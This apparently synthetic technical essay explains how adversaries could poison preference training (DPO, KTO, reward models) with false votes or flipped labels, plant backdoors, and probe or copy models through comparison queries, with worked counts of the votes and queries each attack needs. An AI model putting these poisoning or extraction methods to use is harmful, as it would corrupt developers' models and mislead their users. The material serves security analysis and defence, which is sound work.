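# Can adversaries steer, probe or copy AI models through ranking-style feedback alone?

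## Feedback buttons, preference training and the two directions of attack

Ranking-style feedback records only which of several outputs is better, or whether a single output is good or bad. Chatbots, coding assistants and other products built on language models (programs that write text in reply to a request, called a prompt) collect many such signals from the public, and some developers train on them. An adversary can try to exploit this kind of feedback in two directions. The first is to submit false votes so that the developer trains a worse model or one that serves the adversary. Security researchers call this poisoning, which means adding misleading examples to a model's training data. The second is to make a model choose between options and learn from its choices. The adversary may be able to use them to find the model's decision boundary, where a small change in the input flips its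 answer, or to build a copy of the model, which is called model extraction.

### The signals

The simplest signal is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. In a side-by-side choice, the user picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Coding assistants collect a signal that users hardly notice giving, which is whether the programmer accepts a suggested edit or keeps typing. A full ranking of several answers carries the most information. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, and one ranking of them provides six pairwise comparisons.

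Users' behaviour can serve as feedback in place of their explicit ratings. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users, points out that a customer who gives up politely may leave a friendly comment but still buys nothing. Behaviour has its own biases, so systems that learn from clicks treat a click as a preference for one result over another, not as a judgment that the result was good.

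A developer has to turn each feedback signal into a number. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an example from the code editor Cursor, whose suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day. The model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing none. The expected reward for a suggestion is then positive exactly when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%, so training pushes the model to make suggestions only above that level. The weights matter to an attacker because, in this example, one dishonest acceptance would cancel three honest rejections, though Cursor's real reward is more complicated.

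### One thumbs-up, from the button to the next model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents the whole route from a user's thumbs-up to new training data for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. When a user gives a character's last reply a thumbs-up, Meta logs the reaction with the conversation. Its engineers use these logs to train a classifier, usually a fairly small model, to predict whether a reply will get a thumbs-up. They then take recent prompts from user traffic, have their models write several candidate replies to each, and rank the candidates. The main score comes from a model trained on comparisons made by trained annotators, and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up counts as an extra score. If the best candidate clears a threshold, it becomes a training example for the next chat model.

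After further tuning, the new model goes to a random group of users, typically 10% of traffic, for a week, while a group of the same size keeps the old one. Meta deployed eight versions this way between August 2024 and April 2025.

The reply that earned the thumbs-up does not have to appear in the chat model's training data. The vote slightly shifts a classifier, which is then applied to answers to other people's prompts. Meta's team deliberately kept the vote's influence indirect because users tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A model trained directly on the predicted thumbs-ups could have learned to flatter.

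Other developers take shorter routes from user feedback to the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to ChatGPT used thumbs data as an additional reward in reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and shifts the model towards the kinds that score well. OpenAI also looks at thumbs and side-by-side choices when it tests a finished candidate on a small number of users, so false votes could influence which model it releases without entering training. Cursor's loop is the quickest of the three, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version of the suggestion model and collect the data for the next step.

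### What training does with a preference

Most preference tuning, meaning training that makes outputs people preferred more likely, rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored option's chance rises to 73% with a gap of one and 95% with a gap of three. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions. For longer rankings, developers can use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as repeatedly picking the best remaining option.

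A **reward model** learns such scores from recorded comparisons. Write w for the answer that won a comparison and l for the one that lost. Training then minimises this loss, the penalty for a bad prediction:

Reward-model loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

The loss falls as the score of w rises above the score of l. The developer then trains the chat model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. An output becomes more likely if the reward model scores it above the chat model's typical answers to that prompt, even if no person voted on it.

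**Direct preference optimization** (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the chat model's own probabilities can do the work of the scores. Take the probability that the model now gives to answer y, divide it by the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to y, and call the logarithm of that ratio h(y). It measures how far training has raised or lowered y. Then:

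DPO loss = −log σ(β·h(w) − β·h(l))

The constant β sets how closely the model must stay to the reference. Each training step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, with a larger adjustment the more wrongly the model orders the pair.

The DPO loss improves as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, which can happen while both become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred answer loses probability even as the loss steadily improves. This is common in practice. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that an answer gains probability in a single training step when its true chance of winning its comparisons exceeds the chance the current model implies. An attacker who votes for an answer under DPO can therefore expect to make it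 more likely relative to the answer it beat, but cannot count on making it more frequent.

Thumbs arrive one at a time, with no rival answer beside them, and DPO needs pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed **Kahneman-Tversky optimization** (KTO) for single marks, borrowing from the two psychologists' account of how people weigh gains and losses. With good and bad marks weighted equally, the loss is:

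KTO loss for an output marked good = 1 − σ(β·(h(y) − z))

KTO loss for an output marked bad = 1 − σ(β·(z − h(y)))

Here z is a baseline, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference. A thumbs-up pushes the output up relative to that baseline, and a thumbs-down pushes it down. KTO can also train on pairs by treating the winner as good and the loser as bad, a conversion that Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves call naive.

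DPO and KTO respond differently to a vote that contradicts what the model has learned. Under DPO, the more strongly a pair contradicts the model, the larger its effect on training, up to a maximum. Under KTO, the effect of a mark fades to nothing when h(y) is very far above or below the baseline. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this a protection against mislabelled data, though it also makes KTO ignore some examples that are hard but correct. The protection is missing at the start of training, because the model and the reference are then identical and h is zero for every answer.

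Votes on the same pair can also conflict, and DPO can in principle turn a modest majority, honest or bought, into a large shift in the model's preferences. If 60% of votes favour one answer and β is 0.1, a common setting, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by (60/40)^10, or about 58. But if the reference model favoured the other answer by more than that factor, that answer stays ahead even though most voters rejected it. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, so these figures illustrate a tendency and don't predict actual results.

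### Who asks and who answers

A comparison oracle takes two options and reports only which one scores higher. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, distinguish three kinds. An exact oracle is always right. A bounded-error oracle is right with at least some fixed probability above one half, however close the two options are. A smooth oracle's chance of being right is one half for equal options and grows with the gap between them, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Because both people and language models can serve as the oracle, two different security problems get confused.

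When a user votes, the developer is the one asking and the user is the oracle. The developer wants to learn the hidden scores, but the user may lie. All three definitions assume the oracle is right more often than not, so they don't cover a hostile voter who always picks the worse response.

An attacker can use a model as an oracle by asking it to choose between options or rank them. Even truthful answers can be dangerous because of what they reveal. Researchers already use this set-up for harmless purposes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes how to recover a model's preferences by presenting every pair of items in both orders and in several wordings, many times over, and counting the wins. *BlitzRank* (2026) has the oracle order up to k items at once and measures a method's efficiency by the number of calls it makes. The efficiency of an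 attack is also measured in queries, meaning individual questions put to the model. Some deployed systems return probabilities along with the choice, and *JevBreak* (2026) treats these as a richer signal because they let an attacker see whether the latest change to an input helped.

A user who presses a feedback button acts as the oracle, giving the developer a judgment and learning nothing from the press itself. The user learns something only if the model later changes and the change can be traced to the vote. This is hard even when updates are frequent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that new versions of Cursor's coding agent ship as often as every five hours, but each version draws on billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interactions, and the training signal is noisy enough to need large batches. A user would probably be unable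 to detect the effect of a single vote.

The two answers shown to a user reveal much more about the models than the user's choice between them. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI agents. Each record holds the user's prompt, both agents' working logs, both finished websites and a label for the winner. With ties removed, the label carries at most one bit of information. Anyone trying to copy the models would use the websites and logs and could ignore the label. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and its success with full answers is not evidence that choices alone would be enough to copy a model.

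### Three grades of attacker

People who send in false feedback differ in how much of the training record they control.

| Attacker | Casts the vote | Writes the prompt | Writes the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | Yes | No | No |
| Prompting voter | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly, through the prompt |
| Dataset editor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Like a dishonest hired rater, the voter judges the answers the service shows, and can only make answers that the model already writes more or less likely. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous models, to calculate how much cheating a claimed lead can withstand. GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on 5,868 votes, could withstand the addition of up to 53 forged votes or the flipping of up to 26 existing ones. Flipping a vote does about twice the damage of adding one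 because it also removes an honest vote.

Voters who also write the prompts can do harm without casting a false vote. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulates a manipulator who finds the language in which a favoured model does best against its rivals, then skews the sample by adding comparisons only in that language, with their real outcomes. In training, a voter who writes prompts can also ask for particular content and reward it when it appears, which gives the voter some control over text that is nominally the model's own.

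The dataset editor can enter any prompt, any pair of answers and any label. Theoretical work often considers a narrower version of this attack. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who changes only the labels, up to a fixed number K, to steer DPO towards a chosen behaviour. This attack is similar to voting, but it is much stronger if the attacker can search the whole dataset for the K most damaging labels to flip, because voters can only label the pairs they are shown.

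*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) compares two grades of attacker access in an experiment on planting false facts about invented creatures. The attacker supplied a tenth of the 2,000 training examples. When the attacker had direct access to the dataset, the trained model picked the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials. The model picked it in 51% to 65% of trials, depending on the style of prompt, when the attacker could only submit prompts and votes.

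Success rates and the number of examples an attack needs therefore have to be measured separately for each grade, even though a dataset editor can enter any record a voter could have produced and so could achieve whatever a voter can. Defences also have to be tested separately. A filter that looks for text the model would never have written might stop a dataset editor but would do nothing against a voter, whose records contain only the model's own answers.

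## What an attacker can learn from comparisons: the theory

Each choice a model makes gives an attacker very little information. A comparison of two options has only two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer. A ranking of k items has k! possible orders, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, so it carries at most log₂(k!) bits, which is 4.6 bits for four items and 21.8 for ten. A ranking of ten items settles 45 pairwise comparisons but carries fewer than 45 bits, because many of the comparisons follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. If the model returns only its top choice from ten items, the attacker learns at most log₂(10), or 3.3 bits.

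An answer conveys the most information possible only if every outcome was equally likely beforehand. If the attacker could already predict a choice between two options with 99% confidence, the answer conveys only about 0.08 bits on average, so an efficient attacker keeps asking questions whose possible answers are about equally likely.

Errors reduce the information further. If an answer is wrong with probability e, a standard formula from information theory gives the most it can carry:

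Bits per answer = 1 + e·log₂(e) + (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

An answer that is wrong 30% of the time carries about 0.12 bits, so the attacker needs about 8 times as many answers as with a truthful oracle. At a 45% error rate, the attacker needs about 140 times as many. Reaching these limits requires choosing the questions cleverly. A simpler method is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. With 30% errors, about 30 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong majority to roughly 1%.

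Repeating a comparison also fails if the model makes the same mistake on that pair every time. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) lists such persistent errors as an open problem.

### From choices to numbers

An attacker can use binary search to measure a model's preferences from its choices. Suppose the attacker wants to know how much price affects a shopping assistant's choices. The attacker offers a fixed alternative next to a product whose price can be anything from $0 to $1,000, and looks for the price at which the choice flips. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to about a dollar and twenty to about a tenth of a cent. The attacker has then found a price at which the two options score the same, without seeing either score.

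A smooth oracle becomes less reliable as the options get closer in value, so the search slows down just where it needs to be accurate. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) gives a way around this for functions with a guaranteed minimum curvature. On these functions, three equally spaced points on a line cannot all have nearly the same value. If the search tests several points, at least one pair will therefore differ enough for repeated comparisons to rank them.

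A score may depend on thousands of quantities at once. The attacker then wants its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each quantity, which points in the direction in which the score f rises fastest. To estimate this direction at a point x, the attacker takes a small step of size δ in each of many random directions u, and asks each time whether the new point scores higher than x:

Gradient direction ≈ average of sign(f(x + δu) − f(x)) · u

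The sign is +1 if the step raised the score and −1 if it lowered it. For a small step of size δ in direction u, the change in score is close to δ times u·∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the gradient, so the attacker can tell from the sign whether u points partly uphill or partly downhill. Multiplying each vector by its sign reverses the downhill ones, so all the vectors in the average point at least partly uphill. Their sideways parts cancel, because every random direction has an equally likely mirror image with the same uphill part and the opposite sideways part. The average therefore points along the gradient.

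The argument is exact only for very small steps, because the curvature of f distorts the comparison over longer ones. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) proves that a close variant, which compares two random steps with each other, still points uphill on average if the step is small enough for the slope to outweigh the curvature.

*Sign-OPT* (2019) applies the averaging formula to a classifier that returns only a label. Here f is the distance from an input to the decision boundary in a given direction. The attacker tests whether the boundary is nearer in a slightly different direction by moving the input the old distance in the new direction and checking whether the label changes. The label shows which of the two distances is shorter, so the theory of comparisons also covers decision-based attacks, which use only a model's final decisions.

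Averaging is simple but inefficient. In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so each answer contributes mostly noise. If u comes from a normal distribution, the estimate is off by about √(1.57·(d − 1)/N) after N answers in d dimensions, even with a truthful oracle. This error is the distance between the true and estimated directions, both scaled to length one, and halving it takes four times as many answers.

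Binary search does much better here too. Richtárik and Mahran use a routine that finds the sign of each slope, picks out a slope close to the steepest through a knockout tournament, and then measures every other slope against that one. To compare two slopes, the attacker changes both quantities at once, so that one change raises the score and the other lowers it, and adjusts the mix until the choice flips. At that point the gain and the loss cancel, which gives the ratio of the two slopes. Together, the ratios give the direction. Each halving of the error takes only one more answer per ratio, or d − 1 in total.

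### Searching for the best input

An attacker may want the input with the highest score of all, and finding it takes many such steps. Most of the theory covers convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, so a search can't get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. The papers cover finding the lowest point, and maximising a score is the same problem with the sign of the score reversed.

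Jamieson and colleagues studied strongly convex functions, which curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, and also assumed that the slope changes at a limited rate. In their noise model, the oracle is right with probability at least

1/2 + min{δ₀, μ·|gap|^(κ−1)}

where the gap is the difference between the two values and δ₀, μ and κ are constants. Setting κ = 1 gives a bounded-error oracle. With κ = 2, the advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to the gap near a tie, as in the Bradley-Terry model. They then asked how far from the minimum value a search can still be after T comparisons in d dimensions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

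| Noise | Error that no method can beat in the worst case | Error their method reaches |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 | exp(−c·T/d) | exp(−c·√(T/d)) |
| κ = 2 | √(d/T) | d·√(d/T) |

The constant c differs between the two columns. With κ = 2, cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Jamieson and colleagues also proved that a method that sees noisy numerical values cannot beat √(d/T) either. Showing an attacker only choices instead of noisy scores therefore does not change how the error falls with the number of queries, at least for this class of functions.

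Later papers relax the assumptions. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (2022) covers oracles whose advantage over guessing shrinks as the p-th power of the gap between the two options' values, with p = 1 for Bradley-Terry. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−2p) comparisons if the function is smooth and strongly convex, and ε^(−4p) with the paper's method if it is smooth and only convex. For Bradley-Terry choices, cutting the error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many comparisons in the strongly convex case and 10,000 times as many in the convex case.

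Minimizing a convex function takes far fewer comparisons when the answers are truthful. Richtárik and Mahran define A = LR²/ε, where L limits how fast the slope changes, R is an upper limit on the distance from the starting point to the best one, and ε is the error allowed. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, their method needs about d·√A comparisons in d dimensions, while earlier ones needed about d·A or d². For d = 4,096 and A = 10,000, these formulas give about 400,000 comparisons for the new method and 41 million or 17 million for the earlier ones. For A between 32 and d², the new bound matches what is possible with exact function values, so one bit per query is nearly as good as the full number.

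That result is more about information than about practical attacks. Even for A = 100, one step of the method has to resolve differences of about 5 × 10⁻²³ of the problem's overall scale, and a real model's choices would become effectively random long before differences got that small. Majority voting preserves the bound only if the oracle's reliability stays above some fixed level greater than one half. Bradley-Terry choices do not meet that condition, and Richtárik and Mahran leave the case open.

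Rankings help an attacker, within limits. Tang and colleagues had an oracle name the best k of m options in order, which settles km − (k² + k)/2 pairs, but these pairs overlap. If the oracle names only the best of 100 options, for example, all 99 pairs include that option. Because of this overlap, adding options eventually stops reducing the noise in the gradient estimate unless the ranked list also gets longer. *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (2023) studies asking m separate comparisons at once, with m no larger than d. The search then takes about 1/m as many rounds, which the paper proves is the best possible improvement. Running queries in parallel therefore saves the attacker time, but the total number of comparisons stays about the same.

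Tang and colleagues did not assume convexity. For any smooth function with a lower bound, their method finds a point where the slope is at most of order √(d/T) after T rankings. That point may be only a local optimum, but this is the realistic kind of guarantee for a neural network. Text changes by a whole word or character at a time, so it has no equivalent of a very small step δu. The gradient results therefore apply most directly to images, numerical settings and other inputs that an attacker can change gradually.

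### What comparisons can identify

Noiseless comparisons reveal the order of the options and nothing else about their scores. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, illustrate this with three functions of a point's distance from the origin: the distance itself, the logarithm of one plus the distance, and a function that follows the logarithm up to a distance of one and then jumps to the distance. The graphs differ, but every comparison gives the same result for all three. Where the gradient exists, an attacker can still find its direction but not its steepness, because doubling every score doubles the steepness without changing any comparison.

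Random errors can reveal more than perfect answers. An attacker who asks the same question many times can estimate p, the chance that A beats B, and run the Bradley-Terry formula backwards:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the model picks A over B in 73% of trials, A's score is about 1 higher than B's. Estimating that gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 answers. A system that returns its probability along with the choice would reveal the gap in a single query.

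Wide gaps are hard to measure directly because the weaker option almost never wins. For a gap of 10, the same accuracy would take about 2.2 million answers. An attacker who can find four options spaced evenly between A and B can measure five gaps of 2 and add them up, which takes about 24,000 answers in all.

Because the choices depend only on the gaps between scores, the attacker cannot learn the scores' absolute level from the answers alone, however many they collect. They cannot tell whether both options score well or both score badly unless they already know some option's score and can measure the others against it.

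An attacker may also be unable to learn the function's scale. Chen and colleagues show that if the attacker does not know how steeply the choice probability responds to the gap, a function with a steep response produces exactly the same answers as a function twice as large with a response half as steep. In a language model, the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is, can determine this steepness, so an attacker who doesn't know the temperature learns the gaps only up to a common factor.

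Noise in the comparisons helps most clearly when an attacker wants to estimate an average over many prompts. The following example is adapted from Chen and colleagues. In one model, a change to the input raises the score by 3 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, so its average effect is +1. In another, it raises the score by 1 on the first half and lowers it by 3 on the second, so its average effect is −1. With exact comparisons, the change wins on the same half of the prompts in both models, so an attacker can't tell them apart from any number of answers. With standard Bradley-Terry choices, which are noisy, the changed input wins 61% of the time in the first model and 39% in the second.

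This extra knowledge takes many comparisons to obtain. Chen and colleagues consider a smooth oracle and estimate the gradient's direction together with its steepness, up to the unknown factor. Each answer is nearly a coin flip when the two points are close, and curvature biases the result when they are far apart. For a step of size h and N comparisons, the squared random error is at most about d²/(4h²N), and the bias grows in proportion to h. To get both the random error and the bias down to ε, the attacker needs h proportional to ε and therefore N proportional to d²/ε⁴. If the curvature itself changes at a limited rate, the bias grows only as h², and N falls to the order of d²/ε³. Chen and colleagues proved that no method based on comparisons can improve on either rate. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many noisy answers in the first case and 8 times as many in the second. When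 the oracle is truthful and the attacker estimates only the direction, halving the error takes d − 1 extra answers.

### A worked count

If a model scores each item by a weighted sum of d features, an attacker who wants the direction of the weights to within 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) must distinguish roughly 100^(d−1) directions. N yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^N cases, so the attacker needs at least about (d − 1)·log₂(100) answers. That is about 60 answers for 10 features and about 27,000 for 4,096, a common width for the internal vectors of language models with about 7 billion parameters.

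Known methods come fairly close to this minimum when every answer is truthful. In 10 dimensions, the routine that Richtárik and Mahran use needs 127 answers: 10 for signs, 9 for the tournament and 12 for each of nine ratios. Scheinberg and Xiong instead find d − 1 directions in which the score barely changes, then take the one direction perpendicular to them all.

| Way of finding the direction to within 0.01 | Answers in 10 dimensions | Answers in 4,096 dimensions |
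|---|---|---|
| Minimum from counting | 60 | 27,000 |
| Slope ratios (Richtárik and Mahran) | 127 | 73,711 |
| Perpendicular directions (Scheinberg and Xiong) | at most 127 | at most 77,806 |
| Averaging signs | about 140,000 | about 64 million |

Both binary-search methods need on the order of d·log(d/ε) comparisons. *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes the d inside the logarithm by first finding a rough direction, then searching a narrower range for most of the ratios. In experiments on three test functions, the method used about 85 comparisons in 10 dimensions and 925 in 100 dimensions, with an average error of 0.007. That is about a third more than the counting minimum for that accuracy.

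If 30% of the answers are wrong, the minimum rises to about 500 in 10 dimensions and 230,000 in 4,096.

Copying a whole model would take far more answers. If every combination of values is equally likely, seven billion 16-bit parameters hold 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, so the attacker would need at least that many one-bit answers. Collecting them at a thousand answers a second would take about three and a half years. Rankings of ten items would reduce the number of queries to about 5 billion.

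### Why structure lowers the count

Real models have structure, and anything the attacker knows about it in advance leaves fewer possibilities to tell apart. Suppose the attacker knows that only 10 of the 4,096 features affect the score. It then has to learn which ten they are, which takes about 98 bits, and their relative weights, which take about 60 more. The minimum number of answers drops from 27,000 to about 160.

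*A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that exploits this kind of structure. The method treats each comparison as a one-bit measurement of the gradient and looks for a gradient that best fits the answers while being dominated by a few large slopes. If about s of the d slopes matter, the number of comparisons needed for a fixed accuracy grows as s·log(2d/s), even when a fixed share of the answers is wrong. Doubling the number of irrelevant features therefore increases the number of comparisons only slightly.

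Checking a guess at the gradient direction can also take fewer comparisons than estimating it from scratch. An attacker with a similar public model might want to know whether that model's gradient direction is also right for the target. Tao and colleagues give a randomised test that distinguishes a guess within ε of the true direction from one more than 2ε away, and is correct with probability at least two thirds. The test uses 3,516 comparisons whatever the dimension. That is far fewer than estimating the direction would take in 4,096 dimensions, but more than it would take in 10.

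The count for a whole model shrinks for similar reasons. Many settings of a neural network's parameters compute the same function, and an attacker doesn't need to know which one the developer has. For example, swapping two internal units along with all their connections leaves the function unchanged. A developer may also have built the model by training 4 million extra parameters, a typical number for lightweight fine-tuning, on top of a public model. If the attacker knows the public model, the unknown part holds at most 6.4 × 10⁷ bits, about 1,750 times fewer than the full model. If the target is one of 1,000 known models, ten truthful answers could in principle identify it, provided each question splits the remaining candidates in half.

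## How many false votes it takes to move a trained model: the theory

The number of false votes an attacker needs depends mostly on how strongly the honest votes move the model in the opposite direction. Theorists can calculate this number exactly for log-linear models, which describe each answer y to a prompt by a fixed list of features, ψ(y), and give it a probability proportional to exp(ψ(y)·θ). Training changes only the weights θ. Real language models also learn their features, so these results apply to them only in part.

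### What one flipped label does

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied an attacker who flips labels in a stored set of comparisons before DPO training. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is used there as a general name for preference tuning.) Their main result takes a few lines to derive. Let θ₀ be the weights of the reference model and Δ = ψ(w) − ψ(l) the difference between the features of the winner and the loser. The term that makes the probabilities sum to one is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

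h(w) − h(l) = Δ·(θ − θ₀)

Write m for β times this quantity. The DPO loss for the pair is then −log σ(m), and its gradient with respect to the weights is:

With the honest label: −β·σ(−m)·Δ

With the label flipped: +β·σ(m)·Δ

Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, flipping the label changes the gradient by exactly βΔ, whatever the current weights are. DPO's gradient is larger for labels that contradict the model, so most of the change comes from adding the false label's gradient if the model agrees with the honest label, and from removing the honest label's gradient if it disagrees. The same holds, without the factor β, for a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features.

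Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights θ†, and let g† be the gradient of the honest loss there. The loss adds up all the comparisons and a penalty, (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖², for moving away from the reference, where ‖·‖ means length. It has a single minimum, at the point where the gradient is zero. The attack therefore succeeds exactly when the shifts from the flipped labels add up to −g†. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature list is longer than 1, so no shift is longer than 2β, and

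number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

If the attacker can accept a leftover gradient of length ε, the bound falls to (‖g†‖ − ε)/(2β).

For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 votes on the same two answers favour the first, and the answers have features +1 and −1. Without the penalty, an attacker who wants the model to be indifferent faces a gradient of length 600β, so the bound is 300 flips. The bound is exact here because 300 flips leave 500 votes on each side. With 10,000 votes split in the same proportion, the attacker needs 3,000 flips. An attacker who can only add votes needs twice as many in each case.

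A smaller β weakens flipped votes and honest votes by about the same factor. It makes the attack harder mainly because the penalty's pull does not shrink with β.

### Finding the right labels, and ruling attacks out

The bound does not identify which labels to flip. Flipping a comparison's label produces a fixed shift and can be done at most once, so the attacker needs a subset of comparisons whose shifts add up to −g†. Yang and colleagues note that even deciding whether such a subset exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

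Worst-case hardness is weak protection. In one test, Yang and colleagues took 50 pairs from a public dataset of human preferences, picked seven labels at random, and calculated the weights that flipping those seven would produce. There are about 100 million ways to choose seven labels from 50, but both search methods recovered the right seven, the faster one in about a seventh of a millisecond. The test favoured the attacker, who knew every feature and was searching for a solution certain to exist. The faster method made more mistakes on 401 randomly chosen pairs, many of which had similar shifts.

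Developers can use the same geometry to prove that an attack is impossible. Let B be the length of the longest shift and μ the largest overlap between the directions of any two shifts, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. No K flips can reach the target if

(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B²·(K + μK(K − 1))

With B = 1, ‖g†‖ = 10 and ε = 0, the formula gives a lower bound of 10 flips if some shifts are parallel, the same as the simple bound, and 100 if all the shifts are perpendicular. The 401 random pairs had an overlap of 0.807, which gives a lower bound of 12, and a set chosen for its variety had an overlap of 0.263, which gives 19.

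Such a certificate covers only one target, so a developer who wants to rule out every harmful outcome would have to list them all. Failing the test also does not mean that an attack exists.

### Adding false comparisons

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) asked in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* how many comparisons an attacker must add to an honest dataset. Their attacker is a dataset editor who knows everything about the training and can write a pair of answers with any difference in features. In the table, n is the number of honest pairs, R is the length of the reward model's target weights, and D is the distance from the reference model's weights to the target. The formulas leave out rounding and assume the attacker wants to hit the target exactly.

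| Training method | Enough with no honest data | Enough with n honest pairs | Needed with n honest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | λR²/0.278 | (λR² + 2nR)/0.278 | No bound given |
| DPO | λD²/0.278 | Proportional to βn + λ | λD²/0.278 − n |

The constant 0.278 appears because a pair affects training less the better the model already fits it. A false pair with margin x at the target contributes x/(1 + e^x), which is never more than 0.278. The contribution reaches that maximum when x is about 1.28, so the attacker does best with pairs that the target model fits by about that margin.

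The upper bounds grow with the honest dataset, and they show that an amount of poison proportional to the data is enough. They don't show that the attacker needs that much, although Yang and colleagues describe this work as showing that it does. The lower bound falls by one with each honest pair, because honest pairs might already favour the attacker's target, and it is uninformative once n exceeds λD²/0.278.

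Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to reward-model training, as the target moves further from the reference. That comparison relies on the same lower bound, so it is also uninformative when the honest dataset is large.

Their construction for reward models implies a more useful result. The number of false pairs it uses is proportional to |ω†·g|, where ω† is the list of target weights and g is the gradient of the honest loss at those weights. The count therefore depends on how strongly the honest data pulls the weights away from the target. The term 2nR comes from assuming that every honest pair exerts the maximum possible pull.

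### A proportional count or a constant one

In the example of the 1,000 votes, ten times as much honest data required ten times as many false votes. Experiments seem to contradict this. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. The documents were training texts, not votes, but the arithmetic of competing examples should be similar.

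One way to reconcile the two results is that honest data counteracts false votes only where it bears on the target behaviour. A log-linear example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose one feature is +1 for answers that show the behaviour and −1 for answers that don't. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the attacker adds votes for the behaviour until the model's implied preference for it is 60%. As in the earlier example of a 60% majority, reaching this target multiplies the odds of such answers by about 58.

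At that point each false vote still pulls with a force of 0.08, each honest vote against the behaviour pulls back with 0.12, and the penalty pulls back with 2.03. If m honest votes oppose the behaviour, the forces balance when

false votes = (2.03 + 0.12·m) / 0.08 = 25.3 + 1.5·m

| Honest pairs | None involves the behaviour | 1% oppose it | All vary slightly in the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26 | 176 | 26 |
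| 100,000 | 26 | 1,526 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 26 | 15,026 | 51 |

The number of false votes needed stays constant as honest data grows if that data doesn't involve the behaviour, but rises in proportion to the honest data if a fixed share of it opposes the behaviour. The bounds of Nika and colleagues can't distinguish these cases. With 10,000 honest pairs that don't involve the behaviour, their lower bound for DPO is below zero and their upper bound is at least 44,000, although 26 false votes are enough.

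The last column shows that the number of false votes needed is not strictly constant. In that column, the two answers in every honest pair differ in the feature by 1% as much as those in a false pair, in a random direction unrelated to which answer won. These pairs contain no preference for or against the behaviour, but they still counteract the false votes slightly, because giving weight to an irrelevant feature makes the model worse at predicting honest votes. With a million honest pairs, this effect is about as strong as the penalty, and beyond that the number of false votes needed grows in proportion to the data.

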